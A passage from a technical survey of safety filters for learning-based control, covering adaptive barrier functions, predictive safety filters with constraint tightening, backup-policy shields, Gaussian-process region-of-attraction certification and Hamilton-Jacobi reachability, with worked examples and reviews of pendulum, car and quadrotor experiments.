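Kamaldar's proof fails if the true parameters lie outside θ_max. Engineers can choose a generous bound to reduce this risk, because the adaptive controller does not subtract a worst-case margin. A robust filter does subtract one, so the choice of range affects the comparison. In the cruise-control test, the range included negative drag, which would push the car forwards. The robust filter's calculated steady margin averages 5.9 metres across the lead car's four speeds. Excluding negative drag would have reduced that average to about 1.25 metres without any learning, so most of the filter's extra caution came from physically impossible parameter values.

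Theorem 6 in Kamaldar's paper proves that the adaptive controller always admits every input that the robust filter admits. But while the estimate is too optimistic, the controller can also admit inputs that violate the true barrier condition, and safety then depends on the estimate adapting in time.

Kamaldar's prediction error requires the state derivative ẋ, which many machines can't measure directly. The safety theorem still holds for any bounded error in the derivative, although the parameter estimates may then not converge exactly. The theorem also assumes that the state is measured exactly. Mahmud and colleagues avoid derivatives by using integrals, and Kamaldar proposes a similar filtering technique as future work.

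All three methods require the effect of the input to be known. Mahmud and colleagues also need a model of the rest of the system that is complete except for the values of its constants, and they warn that missing dynamics could lead to a safety violation. Kamaldar assumes constant parameters that enter the equations linearly. Cohen and Belta's safety proof requires less because the correction does not use a model of the drift, which is the system's motion without any input. The drift only has to remain finite at the edge of the safe set.

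A correction that grows without limit eventually exceeds what any actuator can deliver. Cohen and Belta point out that a small gain c leads to larger and more abrupt inputs near the edge. Kamaldar proves that a suitable input always exists, but the proof assumes unlimited inputs. In the cruise-control simulation, both controllers stayed safe even when they reached the wheel-force limits, a case the proof does not cover.

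Given this objection, the design must again account for the parameter range. As in the first worked example, an actuator of limited strength can hold the state only within an interval that shrinks as the worst possible constant grows. The engineer has to place the barrier inside that interval, even if the true constant would allow a wider one.

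## Predictive safety filters that carry a backup plan

An engineer who places a barrier inside the region that an actuator can hold has to calculate that region before the first run. A predictive safety filter does this calculation at run time. Like SHERPA, it plans a backup from the current state at every time step, but it uses an optimiser instead of a random search. Every plan has to end in a set of states already known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed the filter for linear systems in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. Their work on safe exploration, from the same year, covers nonlinear systems.

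### The optimisation problem

Suppose first that the model is exact. The learner proposes an input u_L, and the filter looks for a plan of N inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that solves

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to

- x₀ is the measured state, and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for every step of the plan,
- all planned states and inputs are within their limits,
- the last state x_N lies in the terminal safe set.

The terminal safe set contains states from which a known control law keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. The filter applies only the plan's first input, u₀, and keeps the rest as a backup. If a workable plan can start with the learner's input, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the input unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest input that does start such a plan. Model predictive control also applies the first input of a plan and then replans, but it minimises an objective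 over the whole plan instead of the change to one input.

The terminal set can be very small because planning ahead enlarges the set of states the filter can certify. In the system x' = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.4, suppose the engineer knows only that the state 0 is safe. One input can bring the system to 0 from any state with |x| ≤ 0.33, two inputs from |x| ≤ 0.61, and four from anywhere within the limit |x| ≤ 1. A filter that plans four steps ahead can therefore certify the whole interval without anyone calculating a safe set.

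### Why the backup is never lost

If the model is exact, applying the first input of a plan takes the system to the predicted state x₁. From there, the remaining N − 1 inputs lead to the terminal set, where the known control law supplies one more input that keeps the state inside the set. Together, these inputs form a complete N-step plan from x₁. A better plan may exist, but the optimisation problem is guaranteed to have a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility.

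The argument holds only if the next state matches the prediction and the terminal set is invariant, meaning that the control law keeps the state in the set itself, not just within the system's limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filters also work with terminal sets that aren't invariant. In their pendulum experiment, the terminal set contains angles within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, with the motor off. A pendulum released at 30 degrees soon exceeds that speed and leaves the set, but it never comes near a limit.

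With such a set, the filter may find no full-length plan at some steps. The linear filter then follows the rest of the old plan, correcting deviations by feedback, and switches to the terminal control law when that plan runs out. It returns to the learner as soon as a full-length plan exists again. The nonlinear filter instead solves the problem again with a plan one step shorter, which is always possible because the rest of the old plan is a solution. It still chooses the input closest to the learner's, so it should preserve more of an exploration signal than a filter that replays a stored manoeuvre, as SHERPA did on De Buysscher and colleagues' quadrotor.

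### Leaving room for model errors

When the model's constants are uncertain, the next state almost never matches the prediction exactly. The filter therefore uses constraint tightening, which means it plans within narrower limits than the real ones. The margins depend on how far the real system can drift from the plan.

Suppose that the prediction x' = 1.2x + u is wrong by up to 0.05 at every step. This covers an unknown factor between 1.15 and 1.25, since |x| never exceeds 1. If the system follows ten planned inputs without correction, each error grows by a fifth per step, and the total can reach

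0.05 · (1.2¹⁰ − 1)/0.2 ≈ 1.30.

This is more than the distance from the target to the limit, so no ten-step plan could guarantee safety. Now let the controller measure the state and add −0.5 times the deviation from the plan to each input. A deviation then shrinks to 0.7 of its size at each step, and the total is at most

0.05 · (1 − 0.7¹⁰)/0.3 ≈ 0.16.

The deviation stays below 0.167 however long the plan is. The filter subtracts the possible deviation from the limit on each planned state. It subtracts half of that deviation from the limit on each planned input, which leaves room for the feedback to adjust the input.

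These margins also preserve recursive feasibility. The deviation can reach 0.05 after one step and 0.085 after two, so the plan's first state must stay below 0.95 and its second below 0.915. One time step later, the second state becomes the first state of the new plan, and its limit rises by 0.035 to 0.95. The system may have missed its predicted state by 0.05, of which 0.035 remains after feedback, so the corrected old plan still meets the new limit. The proof now requires only that no single error exceeds the assumed bound.

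For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits at step i by the fraction

εᵢ = ε · (1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε sets the size of the first margin, and ρ < 1 describes how quickly some feedback controller could shrink the squared distance between two nearby trajectories. The engineer does not have to construct this controller, because replanning at each step makes the corrections. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is an error size below which the system stays safe with the chosen probability, if the first problem has a solution. If it has none, the engineer needs different margins or a better model.

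This makes backups easier to find than in SHERPA's original search, because the margins only have to cover the error that remains after later corrections, rather than its full growth without them. The optimiser also helps when a system has many actuators. For a linear system with the usual limits, the problem is convex, so a solver finds a plan whenever one exists. For a nonlinear system, the solver may fail to find a plan even when the proof guarantees that one exists, although the rest of the old plan is a good starting point for the search.

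### How the margins cause interventions

The margins leave the learner less freedom, as the example system shows. The largest error per step is w, and the limits are |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.4. The system uses the same feedback, and plans are ten steps long. The terminal set is |x| ≤ w/0.3, where the feedback alone can hold the state. The current state is x = 0.8, and the learner's proposals are spread evenly over the input range.

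| Largest error w | Limit on the planned state nine steps ahead | Limit on the planned input nine steps ahead | Share of proposals blocked at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 78% |

Up to an error of 0.1, the additional interventions come entirely from the margin on the next state. At 0.2, the planned inputs are also so weak that some plans cannot reach the terminal set in ten steps. A filter using the exact safe set for this error would block 70% of proposals; this filter blocks 8 percentage points more because it is conservative. Above 0.24, the feedback would need more input than the actuator can deliver, so this design cannot certify any proposal. A stronger feedback law could tolerate somewhat larger errors.

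A single error bound for the whole operating region is needlessly conservative if the model is accurate in some places and poor in others. The nonlinear filter can instead confine its plans to states and inputs where the model is accurate enough. If the unknown factor lies in 1.2 ± 0.2, the error can reach 0.2 at the limit but only 0.1 at |x| = 0.5. A filter that plans only within |x| ≤ 0.5 can therefore use margins half as large. It excludes states beyond 0.5 until measurements have narrowed the factor's range, but the learner can collect those measurements inside the permitted region.

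### Two simulations

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the linear filter on a mass-spring-damper system whose assumed mass, stiffness and damping were each 20% off. The position had to stay within ±1, the velocity between −0.4 and 1, and the input within ±2.5. A sum of two sine waves, rather than a learner, moved the system to produce informative data.

The simulation started at position −0.7 and velocity 1, with a first proposed input of 0. The inaccurate model predicted a next velocity of 0.94, which is allowed, but the true system would have reached 1.01. Without margins, the filter would not have intervened. With the margins, the system stayed within its limits, and the filter changed the proposed inputs only near the edge of the safe set.

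Wabersich and Zeilinger calculated the margins from 600 measurements of the true system and give a probability of 0.97 that the margins cover every possible error. Their published matrices imply that the real state may deviate from the plan by up to 0.15 in position and 0.29 in velocity. Correcting these deviations can take an input of 1.39, so the plan may use only 1.11 of the available 2.5. More than half of the actuator's range is set aside for a 20% parameter error. They spread the measurements evenly over states and inputs, which may be difficult to do safely on a real machine before the filter is running. The study does not estimate the parameters from the filtered data, so it does not show how much of the excitation remained after filtering.

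A filter can become less restrictive even if its model does not improve. In a second run with ten-step plans, Wabersich and Zeilinger added the states from successful plans, and all weighted averages of them, to the terminal set. If two plans work from different starting states, the average of the plans works from the point halfway between those states, because the system is linear and the limits are convex. After 115 steps, the terminal set covered a large part of the permitted states. SHERPA's memory of visited states serves a similar purpose, but gives no guarantee for the states between them.

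The nonlinear filter had to keep a pendulum between −60 and 185 degrees while the learner tried to swing it from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner first had to swing it the other way. The learner learned only one number, the time at which to reverse the motor. The filter started with little data, all from around the hanging position, and updated its model after each episode of 70 steps.

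With the filter, the pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. The same learner broke the limits without the filter. With the margins used in this test, the upper limit on the planned angle falls from 185 degrees to about 118 over a 20-step plan, and the plan has to finish near the hanging position. The filter therefore allowed a swing towards the top only if the pendulum could still come back down.

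Interventions became less frequent as the model improved, which the theory predicts, but Wabersich and Zeilinger show this only in a plot and give no counts. The learner's policy was changing at the same time, so the better model may not explain the whole decline. The test also used one standard deviation as its measure of the model's error, and a normally distributed error exceeds that about a third of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the filter would perform when a high probability of safety is required.

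### Recovery after a larger error than expected

If a gust or a badly wrong parameter pushes the system further than the margins allow, the new state may have no valid plan. The optimisation then has no solution, and the filter fails when the system most needs a safe input. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, respond by letting the plan violate its state limits at a price. They first solve

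h(x) = minimum of α·ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_N₋₁‖,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which planned state i exceeds its limit, ξ_N is the distance from the terminal set, measured by a barrier function, and α is a large weight. If a plan without violations exists, h is zero. The filter then looks for the input closest to the learner's among the plans that need no more than these minimum violations.

This relaxation alone does not ensure that the system returns to safety, because the same total violation could carry over from one plan to the next. The limits therefore become slightly tighter with each step of the plan. At each new time step, every planned state moves one step closer to the start of the plan, where the limit is looser, so its violation shrinks. The barrier function reduces the violation at the end of the plan. Together, the tightened limits and the barrier function make h fall at every time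 step until the plan has no violations left.

In one simulation, a car model travelling at about 5 metres per second started outside its limits of 2 metres from the centre line and 45 degrees of heading. All the trajectories shown returned to the safe set, as did those for an unstable linear system.

The guarantee covers only a bounded region around the safe set, and the system may stay outside its limits while it recovers. This is acceptable for a car that has drifted out of its lane but not for a drone that has hit a wall. The convergence proof also assumes no further disturbances occur. A wrong model parameter causes a new error at every step, so the method is better suited to a single unexpected push than to a persistently inaccurate model.

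### Adding stability

To make the system settle at a target as well as stay within its limits, Milios and colleagues add a single condition to the optimisation. They give every plan a stability cost, which adds up the planned distances from the target and the control effort, and require

stability cost of the plan at step k ≤ J(k).

After each step, the bound J falls to the cost of the last plan minus a fraction ζ of the cost just incurred. The engineer sets the minimum value of ζ. A small minimum gives the learner more freedom, while a minimum of 1 makes the system converge about as quickly as ordinary model predictive control requires.

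Milios and colleagues prove two levels of stability. With bounded convergence, the system stays within a distance of the target that depends on its starting state and eventually reaches the target, but it may approach and move away again first. Uniform asymptotic stability rules this out by tying the bound to the current state at every step, so a system that has reached the target must stay there.

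The condition limits the total cost of a run to the cost of the first plan divided by the minimum ζ. With a minimum of 0.1, the learner can incur up to ten times the cost of the first plan. Because this limit is finite, the movement has to die out, and persistent excitation around a fixed target is impossible. Milios and colleagues recommend bounded convergence for collecting data over repeated runs, each of which would have its own limit.

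Milios and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car in which a driver made two lane changes at about 10 metres per second, with a minimum ζ of 0.1. For the first five seconds, the filter passed the driver's inputs, even a harsh steering movement. After that, the inputs would have made the car unstable, and the filter intervened to bring it back to the reference path. A filter that enforced only the limits would have had less reason to intervene, so requiring stability can raise the intervention rate. The analysis assumes an exact model. They outline an extension to uncertain models, using margins like those above, but do not test it.

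### When the backup decides what is allowed

Many filters use a fixed backup policy instead of planning a new manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues compare three of them:

- Model Predictive Shielding simulates the learner's policy for one update interval and the backup policy after that. If this path is safe, the learner keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
- gatekeeper makes the same check for many switching times and lets the learner continue if any of them works.
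- Backup CBF uses the backup policy to define a safe set, then applies the input closest to the learner's that satisfies a barrier condition for that set.

Model Predictive Shielding, gatekeeper and Backup CBF all evaluate the learner's policy by whether a backup manoeuvre would succeed. Suppose a robot is passing an obstacle and its backup is to retreat to the other side. When the robot is halfway past, the retreat may be blocked even though carrying on would be safe. Model Predictive Shielding intervenes here, while gatekeeper's search can find that the retreat becomes possible again later. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that Model Predictive Shielding accepts, as long as it searches at least one update interval ahead. It also accepts the states where Backup CBF is inactive, except possibly at the edge of that region.

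They measured the difference in two simulations with five trials each. In the first, a robot had to reach the end of a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. Its backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car followed a clear lane, and its backup was to move to an empty lane beyond another vehicle.

| Filter | Intervention rate in the hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Intervention rate on the highway |
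|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 71.2% | no | 39.2% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 44.7% | no | 32.5% |
| gatekeeper | 12.5% | yes | 0% |

With the first two filters, the robot kept returning to the pocket, and the car changed lanes even though its own lane was clear. The study does not vary the model's accuracy, so the differences come from the filters' rules. In the hallway, the choice of rule changed the intervention rate almost sixfold, more than the largest error did in the example system above.

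If gatekeeper searches only a short time ahead or tests few switching times, it behaves much like Model Predictive Shielding. Like the other two filters, it depends on the quality of its backup policy and model.

Kim and colleagues do not test Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, but it is less prone to this problem because it has no fixed backup policy. Its optimiser can choose a plan that follows the learner first and switches to a backup later. With an exact model, the same terminal set and a long enough plan, the predictive filter would therefore accept every input that gatekeeper accepts. In the hallway, gatekeeper's predictions covered up to 10 seconds under the learner and another 12 under the backup, so the predictive filter would need a plan of 220 steps to match them. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 simulations used at most 20 steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for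 Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends predictive filters to neural-network models, whose errors are harder to bound over long plans.

A predictive safety filter does not minimise interventions over time, even with a long plan, because its objective counts only the change to the current input. It may pass an input that forces a large correction two steps later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) raises this objection to conventional barrier-function filters and adds a learned estimate of how much the filter will have to intervene later. Such a filter may change an input that is still safe to avoid larger changes later, so it could intervene more often but alter the learner's inputs less overall.

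## Exploring inside a stability region or a reachable safe set

A predictive safety filter plans towards a terminal set that the engineer usually has to supply. Two studies compute safe regions for systems with partly unknown equations and recompute them as measurements come in. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) certifies a region of attraction, the states from which the current policy returns the system to rest. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) computes the states from which a controller can keep the system within its limits despite any unmodelled force up to a certain size.

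### Gaussian processes and their error bands

Both methods start from a rough model and learn its error. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' version, the next state is h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the engineer's model and g is an unknown function rather than a few unknown constants. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the value of such a function at any point and attaches a standard deviation σ to the prediction. It uses measurements at other points and a kernel k, which describes how similar the function's values at two points should be. Fisac and colleagues use a common kernel that, for one variable, has the form

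k(x, y) = s² exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of the function and ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. If **k** lists the kernel values between x and each measured point, K holds those between the measured points, and s_n is the measurement noise, then

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + s_n²I)⁻¹**k**.

The error band is the prediction plus or minus βσ, where β sets the level of confidence. It serves as a bounding model.

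The formula for σ uses the places where the system took measurements but not the values it measured. A surprising measurement therefore shifts the prediction but still narrows the band, at least until the engineer refits s and ℓ.

A Gaussian process's uncertainty band also narrows mainly near the measured points. With ℓ = 0.1, the correlation between the function's values at 0.5 and 0.9 is only 0.0003, so a reading at 0.5 barely affects the band at 0.9. In the first worked example, by contrast, one reading at x = 0.5 narrowed the range of the constant a and improved the prediction for every state. So with a Gaussian process like this one, the system has to visit every region where the model needs to be accurate, as well as vary its movement. If a filter keeps it out of a region, the model stays uncertain there.

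### Certifying a region of attraction

A level set of a Lyapunov function v contains all states x with v(x) ≤ c, for some number c. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state in the set except the target, the system never leaves the set and eventually reaches the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues require this decrease for every next state in the error band.

No computer can check infinitely many states, so they check a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. The test at a grid point x, with the policy's input u, is

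v(μ(x, u)) + L_v·β·σ(x, u) < v(x) − L·τ,

where μ is the predicted next state. The Lipschitz constant L_v is the largest change in v per unit of distance, so the left side is the highest value v can take at the next state. The term L·τ covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ away from x changes the policy's input by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v times as much. The value v(x) itself changes by at most L_v·τ. Together,

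L = L_v·L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v.

A small system shows how data enlarge the region. Let x' = 1.2x + u + g(x), with |u| ≤ 0.4 and the policy u = −0.6x, clipped to the actuator's limits. Take v(x) = |x|, although the theorem requires a function that is also smooth at zero. If g is in fact zero, the policy lowers |x| at each step by 0.4|x| when |x| is at most 0.67 and by 0.4 − 0.2|x| when it is larger, so the true region of attraction is |x| < 2. Suppose the band for g is initially ±0.3 everywhere, ℓ is 1, and every measurement is exact and matches the prediction.

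| Measured states | Certified distance from the target |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0, 0.89 and −0.89 | 1.43 |

Without data, the band is wider than the largest possible decrease, 0.27, so no state can be certified. A measurement at the target certifies the states around it, and measurements at the edge of the certified region then extend it.

The table assumes a check at every state. On a grid with τ = 0.01, the known part of the system gives L = 2.92 and a margin of 0.029. With this margin and one measurement at 0, the test passes only between 0.28 and 0.81. Closer to the target, the decrease is too small to exceed the margin. The Lipschitz bound is also very conservative here, because the actual decrease changes by at most 0.4 per unit of distance.

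### The certified policy as the backup

While exploring, the learner does not have to lower v at every step. It may apply any input that keeps every possible next state inside the certified region, where the certified policy serves as the backup. Learning a better policy therefore also enlarges the region in which the backup works.

In the small system, with a certified distance of 0.89, the learner at x = 0.5 may apply inputs up to 0.15. If it proposes inputs spread evenly over the actuator's range, the filter blocks 31% of them. After the two measurements at the edge, the filter blocks none.

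Berkenkamp and colleagues choose the permitted pair of state and input with the widest band. They prove that, with a chosen probability, no measurement takes the system out of the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm also certifies at least as large a region as an ideal explorer that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes the system can reach any state in the certified region, which may be false for a real machine.

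The process needs a starting policy that stabilises the system in a small region around the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing this policy with the rough model, since most models are accurate near the target. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) objects that methods which assume a known backup policy at every state often solve the problem by assumption. His method assumes a backup only near the target, but it also needs a Lyapunov function, the Lipschitz constants and a reliable error band.

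### The inverted pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has to stay upright. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back up once it tilted past a certain angle. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, so the policy optimal for this model pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region.

The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The program trained it to lower the control cost, with a penalty for failing the decrease condition. It then computed the policy's region of attraction and could return to the previous policy if an update shrank that region. The pendulum never fell during learning. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one, and the new policy returned the pendulum to upright far better than the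 original policy did.

The practical version has no proof of full exploration because the best combination of policy and region is too hard to compute. Berkenkamp and colleagues also replaced the theoretical β, which they considered too conservative, with 2. This gives about 95% confidence at each state, but the theorem requires the band to hold at all states at once. If 20 states had independent errors, the band would cover all of them only 39% of the time. Neighbouring states have similar errors, so the real probability is higher, but the theorem's guarantee still does not apply to the simulation.

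In a related pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp let the system take several steps to return, as a predictive filter does. A limit of four steps gave the best balance. With a limit of five, accumulated uncertainty made the plans too cautious.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Fisac and colleagues write the system as ẋ = f(x, u, d(x)), where the disturbance d(x) stands for everything the model leaves out. At each state, the Gaussian process gives a band that contains d(x) with 95% probability. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system as far inside its limits as possible, while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance in the band at every moment.

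The value of the game, V(x), is the smallest margin to the limits that the system ever has if both sides play perfectly. It is negative if the opponent can force a violation. The safe set consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. A program computes V on a grid by solving a partial differential equation backwards in time until the values stop changing.

The filter leaves the learner's input unchanged while V(x) is positive and otherwise applies the safe policy, which picks the input that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. A smaller change to the learner's input would also keep the system safe, but raising V leaves a safety margin in case the model is wrong.

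For a descending drone, V depends on the braking distance. Suppose full thrust accelerates the drone upwards at 5 metres per second squared, and unmodelled forces can reduce this by up to D. At height y, the fastest descent from which the drone can stop above the floor is √(2(5 − D)y). At 0.1 metres, this is 1 metre per second with an exact model and 0.84 with D = 1.5. If D reaches 5, full thrust may not stop the drone at all.

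### Checking the model in flight

Fisac and colleagues show that the safe policy can keep the system inside a smaller set, V ≥ α, if that set contains the current state and the band contains the real disturbance everywhere on the set's boundary. The band need not contain the disturbance elsewhere.

The program can estimate the probability that such a set exists, but the calculation is slow, and standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 sample points at a time. The quadrotor flights therefore used a local check, which updates the Gaussian process with recent measurements and estimates the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies in the band used to compute V. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over, even if the system is in the middle of the safe set.

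A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the old prediction. If a surprising measurement shifts the prediction by one standard deviation and leaves its uncertainty unchanged, the probability that the true value lies in the old band falls to 83%. A shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. Checking this probability requires only the updated prediction, so the controller can react while the program is still computing a new safe set.

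The check guarantees only that the safe policy will probably not lower V at that moment. The system could still later enter a region where the model is consistently wrong.

### Three quadrotor flights

The experiments used real quadrotors, but the method controlled only their vertical motion, while a separate controller kept them level and in place. The model treated the drone as a point mass with two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. Altitude had to stay between 0 and 2.8 metres. The learner adjusted the weights of a feedback controller by policy-gradient learning, which changes them in the direction that improves performance.

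In the first flight, all weights started at zero, so the drone fell at first. The band was fixed at ±1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. The filter applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. It then intervened repeatedly near the edge of the safe set, so the learner controlled the drone only for brief moments. Fisac and colleagues note that these interventions slowed learning because the learner was on-policy, like Pollack and van Kampen's critic.

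After about 40 seconds, the learner climbed away from the floor and kept control for longer. By 60 seconds, the drone roughly followed its reference, which alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and the filter intervened only during the fast descents. The model had not changed, so interventions dropped because the policy improved rather than because uncertainty fell.

In another flight, the drone started with a hand-tuned controller and was allowed to update its disturbance band. After 10 seconds, the program fitted a Gaussian process to the small amount of data and computed a new safe set in about 2 seconds. The new band was too narrow, and the new safe set was too large. When the drone measured disturbances close to the edge of the band, the online check intervened several times and kept the drone away from the ground. A new model based on 20 seconds of data then gave a safe set between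 the previous two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

In this flight, the filter intervened more after the band had narrowed, because the band was wrong. More data then produced a more cautious safe set and fewer interventions of this kind. The flight is an exception to the simple rule that a wider band means more interventions.

The last experiment tested a disturbance that the designers had not modelled. A smaller drone followed a slow wave-shaped path with a band of ±2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The controller holding the drone in place used some of the available thrust to resist the wind, which also affected the drone's vertical motion. The drone hit the ground several times without the online check, but with the check it detected the mismatch and stayed out of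 the affected area for the rest of the flight.

The comparison supports the online check, but it includes only one flight with the check and one without. Neither this study nor the one by Berkenkamp and colleagues reports an intervention rate.

### Stability or constraint satisfaction

The 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantees stability but does not consider limits on the state. Berkenkamp's thesis adds these limits by allowing only level sets that lie entirely within them. Fisac and colleagues guarantee that the state stays within its limits, but they do not guarantee stability.

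The stability approach can exclude states that the quadrotor needs to reach. A level set of a quadratic Lyapunov function extends equally far above and below its target. With a target of 1.5 metres and a ceiling at 2.8, the largest level set within the limits reaches down to only 0.2 metres, so it excludes the hover at 0.1 metres that the reference path requires, even if the model is exact. A reachable safe set can include both hovering heights, because it does not have to fit around a single target.

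In 2017, both methods were practical only for small systems, and each was tried on systems with two state variables. Suppose each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and τ, measured as the sum of the distances in all variables, is 0.01. Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid then needs 100 cells for one variable, 40,000 for two and about 5 × 10¹⁶ for six, the number of variables in Pollack's three-mass chain. Fisac and colleagues' grid also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they suggested splitting loosely connected systems into smaller parts. Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed refining the grid only where the test needs it, and noted that the system can keep using an old certified policy while the program computes a new one.

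### When the error band is wrong

Both methods can fail if the kernel is unsuitable. In the small system with g unknown, an exact measurement at 0 certifies all states up to 0.89 if ℓ is 1, but none if ℓ is 0.3. An engineer who assumes ℓ is 1 when the function varies on a length scale of 0.3 gets a certificate that the data do not justify.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' theoretical β accounts for the function's complexity and the measurement noise, but it also contains an upper bound on the size of g, measured in a kernel-dependent norm, which the engineer has to know in advance. Berkenkamp and colleagues' exploration proof also intersects each new band with all earlier ones, so states once certified as safe stay certified. If an early band is too narrow, later data cannot widen it. Fisac and colleagues' program recomputes the band from all the data, which is how it corrected the quadrotor's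 overly large safe set.

The online check covers some of these errors, but only after the system has measured them. If the wind had started abruptly at one height, the drone would have had no warning before entering it. The check also helps only if the drone has enough room and thrust for the safe policy to work once it takes over.

### Later work on scaling and calibration

Neural networks have since replaced the grid in many reachability methods. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. It also applies its method to a small racing car whose controller receives more than 16,000 sensor values.

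A network only approximates V, so it may label an unsafe state as safe. According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact value function only in the limit as the error in the equation goes to zero over the whole domain. *ConDR* therefore learns a conservative approximation. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that the network misclassifies and train it further on them. This produced larger certified regions and shorter certification times on all their benchmarks.

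*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the network's error, setting a safety margin from the network's errors on examples held out of training. The resulting probability applies to new situations drawn in the same way as those examples, so it would not cover a fan switched on later.

Exact Gaussian process calculations become slow with large amounts of data. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces them with a faster approximation that has error bounds for the whole domain. Its controller seeks out uncertain states, much like Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm, but plans several steps ahead under explicit limits. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) instead learns a simpler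 type of model and recalibrates its uncertainty during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) trains a recovery policy alongside a Gaussian process and belongs with the filters built on learned models.

The band can also consist of sampled functions, like the ten models in Pollack and van Kampen's search. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves how many samples are enough for at least one to be close to the true system everywhere, with high probability. This number can be very large, and the experiments used far fewer samples.

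All of these methods need sound assumptions about the unknown function. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), for example, also combines a Lyapunov function with a Gaussian process, and the validity of its confidence band depends on an appropriate kernel and a properly tuned β.

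## Safety filters built on learned models

Most of the filters so far start from equations with a few unknown constants, or from a rough model whose error a Gaussian process learns. Even a rough model is hard to write down for a walking robot, because its feet keep hitting the ground. Model-based reinforcement learning usually instead trains neural networks on thousands or millions of recorded steps to predict the next state.

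An engineer who knows a mass to within 20% can bound the resulting prediction error at every state, including states the system has never visited. The weights of a neural network have no physical meaning, so nobody can give such a range for them. A network also returns a definite prediction for any state, whether or not its training data included similar states.

A common way to estimate a learned model's uncertainty is to use a probabilistic ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is represented by the distance between the networks' means, which should be small where they have plenty of data and larger elsewhere.

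### UPSi: planning where the networks agree

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues introduce UPSi, a predictive safety filter that uses an ensemble of neural networks as its model. Like other predictive safety filters, it looks for a plan that stays within the limits, ends in a terminal set and has a first input as close as possible to the learner's. UPSi also requires the plan to stay in the certain set, which contains the states and inputs for which the networks agree well enough.

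For a system with one state variable, let σ² be the networks' combined estimate of the noise variance, and d² the mean squared distance of their predictions from a common mean. The certainty is

g = σ²/(σ² + d²),

which is 1 if the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 as they move apart. For several state variables, UPSi averages a matrix version of this ratio. Frauenknecht and colleagues required a certainty of at least 0.9 for two of their tasks and 0.7 for the third. At 0.9, the disagreement d may be at most a third of the noise σ, and at 0.7 about two thirds. Because the measure is a ratio, networks that overestimate the noise pass the test more easily, although their predicted ranges then also become wider.

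A bounding model returns a wider set of next states when it is more uncertain. UPSi instead rules out uncertain states altogether and, inside the certain set, allows only for noise. With one state variable, the half-width p of the predicted range starts at 0, and each step changes it to

|F|·p + √ε·σ + e.

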